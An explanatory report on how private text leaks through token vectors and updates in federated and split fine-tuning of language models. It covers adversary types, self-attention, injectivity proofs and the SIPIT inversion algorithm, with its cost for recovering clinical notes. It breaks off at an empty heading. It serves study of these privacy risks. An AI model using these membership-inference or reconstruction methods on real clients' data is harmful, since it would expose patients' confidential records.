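# Privacy leakage from token-level embeddings in federated fine-tuning of large language models

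## Federated fine-tuning and what leaves the client's machine

Federated fine-tuning lets several organisations adapt one language model to their private texts without pooling those texts. Each organisation trains the model on its own machines and sends out the result, usually a set of numbers that describes how the model's weights should change. The texts stay on those machines, but the numbers are computed from them and may reveal their content. Privacy researchers have paid particular attention to one part of that computation, the vector that the model holds for each token of a text, often called a token-level embedding.

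A single hospital may have too few clinical notes, or notes that are too uniform, to tune a good model, and privacy rules keep it from sharing them with other hospitals. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, built Fed-MedLoRA for this situation. It tunes the public model Llama-3.1-8B to identify medical problems, treatments, tests and drugs in clinical notes. Two collections of notes stood in for two hospitals. On one of them, the stronger variant, Fed-MedLoRA+, scored 0.860 at linking related items (on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect), against an average of 0.648 for models trained at a single site. It scored 0.850 at identifying the items, against 0.856 for a model trained on the pooled notes. Hospitals therefore have a reason to join such a scheme, and on this last measure they lose little accuracy by keeping their notes on site.

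### Tokens and token vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A public program, the tokenizer, turns a note into a list of token numbers, and the model first replaces each number with a vector from a table. A token's vector, called its static embedding, is the same in every sentence. For example, the token "discharge" has the same static embedding in "purulent discharge from the wound" and "ready for discharge on Friday".

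The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). In each layer, self-attention adds a weighted mixture of information from other positions to each vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. In models of the Llama and GPT type, the added information comes only from earlier positions. After one layer, the vector for "discharge" is no longer the same in the two sentences, because one now contains information from "purulent" and the other from "ready for".

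A token vector, also called a hidden state or an activation, is the vector at one position after one or more of these layers. Its width, the number of entries, is 768 in the older model BERT-Base and 4,096 in Llama3-8B. In Llama3-8B, a note of 800 tokens, the longest input that Fed-MedLoRA accepts in training, produces about 3.3 million numbers at every layer.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google designed federated learning with phones in mind and introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). A server holds the current weights $w_t$ of the shared model and sends them to the clients, the parties that hold the private data. Client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples and returns an update. The server combines the updates into new weights $w_{t+1}$, and the next round begins.

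In the simplest version, FedSGD, each client computes a single gradient $g_k$, which records for every weight how the average error on the client's data would respond to a small change in that weight. The server averages the gradients, giving more weight to clients with more data, and takes one step in the direction that lowers the error:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples and $\eta$ is the step size. The other version, FedAvg, saves communication by having each client do more work between messages. The client splits its data into small batches and takes a gradient step on each, possibly over several passes, before returning its changed weights $w^k$. The new model is the weighted average $\sum_k (n_k/n)\, w^k$. A hospital with 1,000 notes that makes two passes in batches of four takes 500 steps before it sends anything. If it makes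 one pass with all its notes in a single batch, FedAvg reduces to FedSGD.

The difference between FedSGD and FedAvg matters to anyone trying to infer the data from an update. Under FedSGD, the server receives a gradient computed at weights it knows exactly. Under FedAvg, it receives the accumulated effect of many gradients, each computed at slightly different weights, and it never sees the intermediate weights. Results that assume FedSGD, such as those in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), therefore need to be retested before anyone applies them to FedAvg.

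McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and will generally contain much less. But they also gave an example of an update that reveals a user's words. If the model's input is a bag of words, with one feature for each word in the vocabulary, the gradient is non-zero only for words in the user's text, so anyone who sees it can list them. A table of static embeddings behaves in much the same way if clients train it, since a text affects only the rows for its own tokens. Freezing the table prevents this direct leak, as Deng and colleagues point out, but text can still leak through token vectors.

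### What a client trains

Freezing most of the model is now common practice, mainly to reduce the amount of data sent. Li and colleagues calculate that sending all 8,030,261,248 weights of their model would take 29.92 GB per site in each round. In parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the public model stays fixed, and clients train and share only a small module.

An adapter is one such module. It consists of two small layers inside a transformer layer, the first of which shrinks each token vector while the second restores its width. The more popular choice is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left the original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and added a second path beside it:

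$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

The vector $x$ is the layer's input and $h$ is its output. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, two thin matrices whose short side is the rank. At rank 16, the value used in Fed-MedLoRA, they have 131,072 entries together, whereas a square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million. Fed-MedLoRA trains 41,943,040 numbers over the whole model, about half of one per cent of the total. Some designs send even less. In *FedLoVA* (Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos, 2026), clients train LoRA matrices on the query and value projections in self-attention but share only those for the value projection, which cuts communication by up to 7.8 times compared with earlier federated methods.

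A client that sends fewer gradients gives an attacker less to work with, but 42 million numbers is still a lot compared with a note of 800 tokens, and how much they reveal depends on how they relate to the note. In *Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Federated Large Language Models*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) warn that the added layers may introduce weaknesses of their own. They consider a module on top of the frozen model, one in series with its layers (an adapter) and one in parallel (LoRA). In every case the module's input, $x$ in the formula above, is a hidden representation of the client's text at a fixed point in the model. Except in the first layer, where it still comes straight from the static embeddings, $x$ comes from a token vector. Li and colleagues list inversion of gradients or adapters, memorisation and membership inference among the risks that remain in their system.

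### Two pipelines

In ordinary federated fine-tuning, the kind described so far, no token vector leaves the hospital. The hospital runs the whole model, the token vectors exist only in its own memory, and it sends an update that it has computed from them. (The gradient of a weight matrix combines the vectors that entered the matrix with error signals from later layers; the algebra comes with the attacks that use it.)

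However, the client needs enough graphics memory to run the whole model. Li and colleagues measured a peak of about 14 GB during training, even with the frozen weights compressed to four bits each. A clinic without such a machine might prefer split learning, which Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues adapted to medical settings in *Split learning for health* (2018). The client runs only the first few layers of the model, up to the cut layer, and sends that layer's output to a server. The server runs the remaining layers and returns the gradients that the client needs to train its own part. When the model is a transformer cut after one or more of its layers, the client sends the server the token vectors themselves, one for every token of every note in the batch.

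Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020) combined the two approaches in *SplitFed*. In split-federated learning, all clients work in parallel and send their cut-layer outputs to a main server, while a separate fed server averages the updates to the client-side layers. Thapa and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that the main server could recover the raw data if the client-side layers were large enough, because it would first have to infer those layers' weights. This argument is much weaker for language models, because fine-tuning starts from a public model and the main server's operator can therefore begin with a close copy of the client's layers.

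In the basic form of split learning, the client also sends the labels, or correct answers, so that the server can compute the error. A hospital training a classifier might send diagnoses. When a model learns to predict the next token, the labels are the input text itself, shifted by one position. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a client that sends such labels has handed over its text. A U-shaped split avoids this by having the client keep the last layers as well as the first and compute the error itself. This doubles the traffic, because vectors and gradients must each be sent twice.

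| Pipeline | What a client sends | What the server side sees | What other clients see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated | Update to the trainable module | Each client's update | The averaged module |
| Split, two parts | Token vectors at the cut layer; labels | Token vectors and labels | The client-side layers, if clients take turns and pass them on |
| Split, U-shaped | Token vectors at the cut layer; gradients from the client's last layers | Token vectors and gradients, no labels | As in the two-part split |
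| Split-federated | As in either split, plus an update to the client-side layers | Main server: token vectors, and labels unless the split is U-shaped. Fed server: client-side updates | The averaged client-side layers |

The first row applies when the server receives each update separately. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that plain FedAvg works this way and that the missing protection can be added with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the combined update. Secure aggregation does not fit designs such as Fed-MedLoRA+, whose server needs the individual modules because it tests each hospital's module on a small validation set to decide how much weight to give it.

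### Adversaries and their goals

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but analyses everything it receives. In the hospital example, a cloud company or the university that coordinates the project might run it. Deng and colleagues assume this adversary has the model's weights and each client's gradients for the trainable module, but no other knowledge of the client's data. The attack leaves no trace in the training because the server does nothing unusual.

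A malicious server alters what it sends to clients. Vu and colleagues study a server that sets the weights of the trainable module, and its architecture if the protocol allows, so that honest training produces an update that reveals the client's data. In split learning, a malicious server can return forged gradients that push the client's layers towards outputs that are easy to invert. *Dealing Doubt* (2024), a survey of attacks that rebuild data from gradients, bases its classification on the distinction between curious and malicious parties and describes how malicious ones break existing defences. The hospitals would have to ask whether they can check what they receive from the server as well as what they send.

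The remaining adversary is another hospital. An honest-but-curious client normally sees only the averaged module, and how well the average hides each client's contribution depends on the number of participants. With only two hospitals, either one can recover the other's update by subtracting its own share, if it knows how the server weighted the two. *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data* (Wilson, Yue and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the danger for images but leaves open how much text a client could recover this way.

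Any of these adversaries may pursue one of two goals, membership inference or reconstruction. In membership inference, the adversary already has a text and wants to know whether it was in a client's training data. Deng and colleagues count only an exact match as a success, so a note that merely resembles a training note should be classified as a non-member. Membership alone can be private information. NIST (2025) gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where taking part discloses something private. Someone who has a patient's referral letter and learns that it was in the training set of such a study has learned the diagnosis. In reconstruction, which is more ambitious, the adversary has no candidate text and tries to recover one from what it sees. A membership test can help with this if it is reliable and takes little compute, because the adversary can use it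 to check many guesses.

A finished model may also memorise training text and reproduce it for its users, but that is a different channel of leakage. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a British government post, also separates attacks on the trained model from attacks on the updates.

### The argument in premises

The attack by Vu and colleagues searches the client's data for a target pattern, which in practice is the vector of a single token. They argue that even one token's vector can reveal much about the input, because "each token can embed the signature of the entire sentence".

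1. A token vector depends on the sentence around it, so closely that it differs whenever the text it depends on differs. This property is the sentence signature. Vu and colleagues assume that different texts give different vectors, and call the assumption "quite reasonable" for language models; they do not prove it.
2. The pipeline exposes the token vector, as in split fine-tuning, or a function of it, as when a client sends an update.
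3. The adversary can compute the same vector for a candidate text, because the tokenizer and the frozen weights are public, and can check for its presence in what the client sent. Or the adversary can invert the vector, or the function of it, with no candidate at all.
4. Private text can therefore be inferred: by membership inference if the adversary has a candidate, and by reconstruction if it can invert what it sees.

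## How self-attention puts the sentence into each token's vector

The argument's first premise is that a token's vector changes whenever the text it depends on changes. Vu and colleagues base this premise on the strong connections that language models create among tokens through self-attention. The self-attention formula determines which words can influence a given vector, and experiments on trained models give some idea of how much information about those words the vector holds.

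### One attention layer

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the vectors that enter a layer, one for each of the $n$ tokens in a text. An attention head multiplies each of them by three matrices of learned weights to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The queries and keys determine how much weight each position gets, and the values are the content that the head mixes. For position $i$, the head computes

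$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is larger the better the query and the key match. The exponential makes every weight $a_{ij}$ positive, and the denominator makes the weights for position $i$ add to 1, so the output $z_i$ is a weighted average of the values. In a bidirectional encoder such as BERT, $j$ and $m$ run over all positions in the text. In a causal decoder such as GPT or Llama, they run only from 1 to $i$, a restriction known as the causal mask.

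Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key, 64 in BERT-Base. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, also introduced the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Without this scaling, the dot products of long vectors tend to be so large that nearly all the weight falls on one position.

A layer has several heads, 12 in BERT-Base and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, each with its own matrices. The layer joins their outputs end to end, multiplies the result by a further matrix $W_O$ to restore the width of a token vector, and adds it to the vector that came in:

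$$y_i = x_i + W_O\,[z_i^1; \dots; z_i^H], \qquad x_i' = y_i + f(y_i)$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads and $f$ is the feed-forward network. The two additions are residual connections, or skip connections, which pass the old vector on unchanged, so each layer only adds a correction to it. Real models also rescale the vectors, which these formulas leave out. Because $f$ works on one position at a time, only attention moves information between positions.

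The next layer repeats the procedure on the vectors $x_i'$. In "purulent discharge from the wound", the first layer can add information about "purulent" directly to the vector for "wound". The second layer can also add this information through the vector for "discharge", which already contains some of it.

### Ann, Bob and word order

A toy model with two entries per vector shows the effect. Its static embeddings are (1, 0) for "Ann", (0, 1) for "owes", (1, 1) for "paid" and (−1, 0) for "Bob". The model has one attention head, which gives every position the same weight, and no feed-forward network. Its value weights and $W_O$ are both identity matrices, so each value equals its input vector.

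In "Ann owes Bob", the average of the three vectors is (0, 0.33). The residual connection adds Bob's own vector, which gives (−1, 0.33). In "Ann paid Bob", the average is (0.33, 0.33), and Bob's vector becomes (−0.67, 0.33). The token "Bob" is the same in both sentences, but someone who knows the four embeddings can tell from its new vector alone which verb came before it.

If the first two words swap places, the average stays the same, and so does Bob's vector. This also holds for non-uniform attention, because the weights depend on the vectors and not on their positions, so each word keeps its weight when it moves. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves more generally that, in a transformer with no information about position, reordering the input tokens reorders the output vectors in the same way and changes nothing else. Bob would get the same vector in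 "Ann owes Bob" as in "Bob owes Ann", and an adversary could not learn from it who owed the money.

The proof does not carry over to causal decoders, because the mask itself treats positions differently. A second layer in the toy model makes this visible:

| Sentence | Bob after one layer | Bob after two layers, bidirectional | Bob after two layers, causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann owes Bob | (−1, 0.33) | (−1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.94) |
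| owes Ann Bob | (−1, 0.33) | (−1, 1) | (−0.83, 1.28) |
| Ann paid Bob | (−0.67, 0.33) | (0, 1) | (0.44, 0.94) |

With the mask, the vector for "owes" contains information about "Ann" after the first layer only if "Ann" came before it. The vector for "Bob" picks up the difference one layer later. Large models can use this too. Haviv, Ram and colleagues trained causal models with no explicit position information and found them competitive with standard ones (*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, 2022).

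Most models get explicit information about position. BERT adds a position vector to each static embedding before the first layer, and Llama rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. In both, word order can affect a token's vector from the first layer onwards.

### What each vector can depend on

The input to the first layer carries no context, and a LoRA module on that layer's query or value projection receives this input directly. A module on the same layer's feed-forward network receives vectors that already contain context, because that network comes after attention.

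After the first attention step in a bidirectional encoder, the vector at position $i$ can depend on the whole text. In a causal decoder, it can depend only on tokens 1 to $i$, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out. Adding layers does not change this limit, because a later layer mixes into position $i$ only vectors from position $i$ or earlier, and each of those depends only on tokens up to its own position.

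In the note "Ready for discharge on Friday", a Llama model's vector for "discharge" can reflect "Ready for" but not "on Friday", whereas BERT's can reflect both. If someone changes token 400 in an 800-token note, the first 399 vectors in a decoder stay the same and the other 401 may change. In an encoder that takes in the whole note, all 800 may change.

Because of the causal limit, the first token's vector in a decoder contains no information about the tokens that follow. In many models the first token is a fixed marker for the beginning of the sequence, so its vector at every layer is the same for every text. The last token's vector can contain information from the whole text. An adversary who wants a vector that identifies the whole text must therefore take it from the end in a decoder, while in BERT any position might do.

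Because each token in a decoder attends only to itself and earlier tokens, an adversary who has just the first page of a referral letter can compute the decoder's vectors for that page exactly, whatever the second page contains. With BERT, they would need the client's entire input. A match on the opening words proves little, though, if many letters begin the same way. If several documents are packed into one input, as is common in pre-training, and the mask doesn't separate them, a letter's vectors also depend on the letters packed before it, so they won't match the vectors the adversary computes from that letter alone.

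### How much context the vectors hold

The formula establishes what a vector can depend on, but a trained model might in principle ignore most of the context. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, were among the first to measure how far context enters the vectors. They passed 408 examples from a collection of paraphrases through BERT-Base, each between 26 and 92 tokens long. For every token vector $e_j$ in a layer, they computed how strongly it responds to a small change in each input vector $x_i$, and expressed the result as a share of the total:

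$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

After the first layer, a token's own input accounted for a median of 30.6 per cent of its vector's sensitivity to the inputs. This share fell to 14.4 per cent after layer 6 and to 10.7 per cent after layer 12, the last. Nearly nine tenths of the final vectors' sensitivity was to other positions, mostly nearby ones, although distant tokens gained influence in the later layers. A token's own share was still far above the 1.7 per cent that an equal split among 58 tokens, the average length, would give it. For 30 per cent of tokens, however, another token's input contributed more in the last two layers.

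These shares measure sensitivity, not how much content can be recovered. To test recovery, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from token vectors back to input vectors and looked for the nearest match within the same sentence. Even in the last layer, this identified the token itself 93 per cent of the time. Maps trained to find a neighbour one, two or three places away succeeded much less often, and their accuracy fell with both distance and depth. BERT's vectors evidently depend on neighbouring tokens but don't store them in a form that such a simple method can reliably recover.

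Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, tested for more specific information by training a small classifier, or probe, on one word's final-layer vector to predict a property of another word in the same sentence. For each task, they generated 4,000 training and 1,000 test sentences of five words, such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". A probe might use the vector for "questioned" to predict whether the subject was singular or plural. The sentences offered no other clues, and static embeddings of the remaining words predicted the property no better than chance.

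The probes on GPT were at chance on words before the subject, as the causal mask requires, and recovered the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly from words after it. The probes on BERT recovered number and animacy easily from all positions, but recovered gender only about 75 per cent of the time from words other than the subject. Increasing the distances with a relative clause and adjectives changed little. In a harder task, the probe had to pick the subject noun out of 30 candidates. It did far better than chance (about 3 per cent) but was well short of perfect.

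BERT-Base and the first GPT are small by today's standards, and five-word sentences are much shorter than clinical notes. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct measurement on larger models. It attempts to reconstruct a whole text from the vector of its last token. An adapter trained on 640,000 Wikipedia passages converts this vector into input for a second language model, which then generates the text. The table gives the scores for 16-token passages, using the best layer of each model. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in individual words between the original and the reconstruction, from 0 to 1. The topic score, also from 0 to 1, is another language model's rating.

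| Model whose vector they decoded | ROUGE-1 | Topic score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | 0.89 |

So roughly half the words of a short passage could be recovered from one vector. Performance fell sharply when Zhao and colleagues trained the system on vectors paired with unrelated texts, so the second model was not just guessing plausible Wikipedia prose. Longer passages were harder to recover. For Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-1 fell from about 0.60 with 8 tokens to about 0.36 with 64, though the topic was preserved better than the words. For Llama-3.2-3B, ROUGE-1 was down to 0.30 at 128 and 256 tokens, and common words probably account for part of that score.

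On short clinical summaries, a type of text absent from the adapter's training data, the scores were 0.37 for Mistral-7B and 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B. The reconstructions kept some of the clinical context but also invented details, including an implausible body mass index. These results are a lower limit on the information in the vector, and a better decoder might recover more, so the errors offer a hospital little reassurance.

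Other work on recent models suggests that context builds up along the text and then levels off. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy, or variety, of Llama 3.2-1B's token vectors at positions from 1 to 1,024 across 262,144 texts. Entropy rises with the number of preceding tokens until it reaches a ceiling, which happens later in deeper layers. The paper concludes that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and discards or distorts whatever exceeds it. This fits the decline with length that Zhao and colleagues found, though the ceiling may partly reflect the simplified code used to estimate entropy.

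The context is also spread unevenly over the tokens. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found that punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" carry a surprising amount of it. The vector of a full stop could therefore be useful to an adversary, since in a decoder the full stop comes after the whole sentence. In contrast, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b had particular trouble recovering the preceding tokens from the last token of a name, such as "Star" from "Wars". The paper attributes this to the model merging the pieces into a single item. If so, the vector may still encode the name in another form.

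The main counter-evidence comes from He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*. They gave Qwen3-8B short prompts that contained a person's name and asked for the name back. When they let the final position draw on the surrounding words but not on the name itself, the model almost always gave a wrong name or none. They conclude that the surrounding tokens generally do not store the name. Adding a fitting description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", substantially increased the number of correct answers, though most answers were still wrong. A false description or the vague "a human" made little difference.

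This result concerns what Qwen3-8B can use to answer a question, and a decoder trained for the purpose might extract more. The same experiments show that the surrounding vectors depend on the name. When He and colleagues stopped the surrounding tokens from drawing on the name, the model often failed to copy it exactly, even though the final position still had direct access to it. Restoring the connection in only two layers improved the model's answers substantially.

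Such a difference can be enough for membership inference, since the adversary compares vectors and does not need to decode them. Low scores on reading tasks are therefore much stronger evidence against reconstruction than against the first premise. Better models may also give the adversary more useful information. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) finds that, across 47 models, better performance is associated with less information about the current token and more about its local context.

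### Whether deep attention makes tokens alike

If each layer mixes every vector with the others, the vectors might all end up the same after enough layers. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that this happens in a network made of attention layers alone, with no residual connections and no feed-forward networks. Let $r$ measure how far the token vectors of a text are from being identical. One layer reduces it to at most

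$$r' \le \frac{4 \beta H}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, r^3$$

where $\beta$ is a bound on the size of the weights. The cube makes the collapse extremely fast. If the factor in front is 1 and $r$ starts at 0.5, it is below 0.00000001 after three layers. The name for this is rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all identical has rank 1.

Removing the residual connection from the bidirectional version of the toy model causes the collapse in one step. All three vectors in "Ann owes Bob" become (0, 0.33). With the residual connection, attention adds (0, 0.33) to each original vector, so the differences between them don't change.

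Dong and colleagues found the same contrast in real models. They ran BERT, ALBERT and XLNet on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. In all three models, the token vectors quickly converged without the residual connections but not with them. They attribute this to the many paths of different lengths that residual connections create from input to output, including one that skips every attention layer and leaves the input unchanged. They could not prove a tight lower bound on how different the vectors remain, and left that as an open problem.

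In *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, Cirrincione (2026) proved that an attention layer with a residual connection and fixed weights raises the rank of almost every input whose rank is below the maximum. Exact cancellation is possible but has probability zero. This is a weak guarantee, because a matrix of token vectors can have full rank even when the vectors are almost parallel. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes a partial collapse of this kind, in which many but not all token vectors in a text come to point the same way, in ordinary transformers including GPT-2 Medium.

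Training experiments also suggest that the residual connection prevents collapse. *Force without transmission* (2026) reports that weakening this connection led to collapse in networks of 9 to 11 million parameters. With the connection intact, neither stronger weight decay nor larger initial weights caused a collapse. These networks are tiny, but the finding agrees with the theory and with the tests on BERT.

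Even a complete rank collapse would not refute the first premise, because the signature depends on differences between texts, while Dong and colleagues' theorem is about differences between tokens in one text. Without its residual connection, the toy model gives every token the vector (0, 0.33) in "Ann owes Bob" and (0.33, 0.33) in "Ann paid Bob", so any one token's vector is still enough to identify the verb.

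Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a more relevant danger to the signature, representational collapse, in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*. Suppose a long text ends in the same token twice. In a decoder, the second-to-last vector is also the final vector of the text without the repetition. As the text before the repeated tokens grows, these two vectors can move very close together, which gives two different texts nearly the same signature. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* cites a proof that, under some conditions, different texts never give identical vectors, but a small difference is easier to lose in rounding or noise.

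Barbero and colleagues argue that trained models limit this mixing by directing much of their attention to the first token. If a decoder begins every text with the same marker, a head that attends mainly to that marker adds no information about the text. They counted the heads that place an average of at least 80 per cent of their attention on the first token. These made up 46 per cent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B model. In the 8B model, about 550 of the 1,024 heads fall below that threshold.

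Such heads slow the spread of information but don't stop it. In a test on Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues replaced a single word in a prompt, such as "greatest" with "best", and followed the change through the layers. The change reached the vectors of other tokens with or without the initial marker, but it was much stronger without it.

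## When a token vector identifies its sentence, and when it can be read back

An adversary may be able to tell from a change in a token's vector that two texts differ, without learning what either contains. We distinguish three properties because attacks on federated fine-tuning do not all rely on the same ones.

*Distinctness* means different texts give different vectors. It depends only on the model, and it is what the argument's first premise calls a sentence signature. *Checkability* means someone who holds a candidate text can compute its vector and compare it with the client's. To do this, they need the tokenizer, the weights up to the layer that produces the vector, and everything else in the input that affects the vector. *Decodability* means someone can find the text from what they see, without a candidate.

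Membership inference requires checkability and distinctness. An adversary who can repeat the client's computation exactly can rule out any candidate text whose vector doesn't match, even if the model sometimes gives two texts the same vector. A match proves that the client used the candidate only if no other text gives that vector. Reconstruction requires decodability, unless the adversary can narrow the text down to a short list of candidates. For example, an adversary who knows all of a referral letter except whether a test was positive or negative can compute the vectors for both versions and see which one matches.

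Checkability can fail when a client trains with dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries to zero, because nobody else can then compute the client's vectors exactly. It can also fail under FedAvg, where the trainable modules change after the first local step and the vectors above them drift away from those the server can compute. The signature identifies the token sequence, not the exact text. For example, uncased BERT turns "May" and "may" into the same token, so swapping them leaves every vector unchanged.

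### The injectivity theorem

Vu and colleagues assumed distinctness. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for decoders under certain conditions in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Under those conditions, the function that maps a token sequence $s$, of any length up to the model's limit, to the final-layer vector $r(s;\theta)$ at its last position is injective, meaning that two different sequences never give the same vector. Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights.

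Suppose that the weights start at random values from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and that training then takes some finite number $T$ of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one, the trained weights $\theta_T$ satisfy

$$s \neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all pairs of texts at once. The model must be a causal decoder whose components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness which means that a power series describes the function around every point. The activation functions in GPT-2 and Llama meet this condition. The remaining requirements, a width of at least 4 and at least one attention head per layer, are trivial.

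The theorem is about the last position, but in a decoder it extends to every position, because the vector at position $i$ is the same as the last vector the model would produce if the text ended at token $i$. In "Ready for discharge on Friday", the vector for "discharge" therefore identifies the words "Ready for discharge". The proof also works for a model cut off after any layer.

The proof starts with two different texts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights:

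$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, much as a curve in a plane has no area. One setting of the weights that separates the two texts rules out the first possibility, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand. If the texts end in different tokens or have different lengths, the construction switches off every layer. The last vector is then just a static embedding plus a position vector, which can be chosen to differ between the texts. If the texts differ only earlier, the construction makes one attention head put almost all its weight on the first mismatch and copy the difference into the last vector.

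With random initial weights, the probability that these two texts collide is then zero. The number of possible texts is finite, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero. We still need to show that training cannot move the weights to values that cause a collision. A gradient step can stretch or bend the space of weights, but outside a set of volume zero it cannot flatten a region with positive volume into one with zero volume.

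The part of the proof about texts of different lengths uses a separate learned vector for each position, as in GPT-2. Llama rotates queries and keys instead, so this part doesn't cover it. In a rotary model with no start marker, "no" and "no no" (as one and two copies of the same token) get the same last vector, whatever the weights. All the values are equal, so every weighted average of them is equal too, and each layer passes identical vectors to the next. Adding a start marker removes this forced equality. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) states the theorem in a form that allows for such cases. For each layer, either some pair of texts gets the same last vector at every setting of the weights, or different texts share a last vector only on a set of weight settings with volume zero.

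Von Strauss also notes that the guarantee does not cover gradient clipping, hard limits on the weights or low-precision updates, all of which are common. A real computer can represent only finitely many weight values, so an argument about volume is an idealisation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from token vectors to the model's next-token probabilities, and the same caveats apply there. The theorem does not cover encoders such as BERT.

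This is why tests on trained models matter. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a mixed collection, and compared the last-token vectors of all pairs (about 5 billion). They counted a pair as a collision if its vectors were less than 0.000001 apart, and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the layers and 0.620 after the last. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision.

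In a smaller test that bears more directly on the sentence signature, Nikolaou and colleagues gave 10,000 different 50-token openings the same ending, "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The last token, its neighbours and the next word, "dog", were the same every time. Even so, the last token's vector in Llama-3.1-8B was enough to tell all 10,000 openings apart. The smallest distance between any two of these vectors was 0.046 after the first layer and 6.227 after the last.

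### Recovering a text one token at a time

Injectivity guarantees that only one text can produce a given vector, but it provides no method for finding that text and no limit on how long the search might take. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so an adversary with only the last vector of a 20-token text has about $10^{94}$ candidates to search.

SIPIT, the recovery algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues propose, avoids this search by using the vectors at all positions of one layer instead of a single vector. Because of the decoder's causal mask, each vector depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the adversary can recover the text one token at a time. The algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces the first vector, then keeps that token and does the same for the second vector, and so on to the end of the text. For 20 tokens this takes at most 20 × 50,257 checks,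 about a million.

SIPIT also uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 twenty-token prompts, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took about 65 minutes. On Llama-3.1-8B, with the weights compressed to four bits, SIPIT recovered all 50 ten-token prompts in about nine minutes each, trying only about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary per token. At that rate, an 800-token clinical note would take roughly 12 hours on one graphics processor, which is slow but feasible for someone who wants a particular note.

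Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovering text efficiently from a single vector to future work. The best evidence on that problem still comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose system recovered about half the words of 16-token passages. A bigger decoder did not help, as one with 72 billion parameters scored 0.51 for word overlap on vectors from Mistral-7B, while one with 3 billion scored 0.52. Fine-tuning the decoder as well as the adapter raised the score by only 0.03.

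If the theorem applies, the vector determines the whole passage, including the words that the system missed, but extracting them is difficult. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible if "an inversion function can be practically found". By that standard, the full set of a decoder's vectors is invertible, but the last vector of a long text is not, at least with current methods.

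### Which tokens resist recovery

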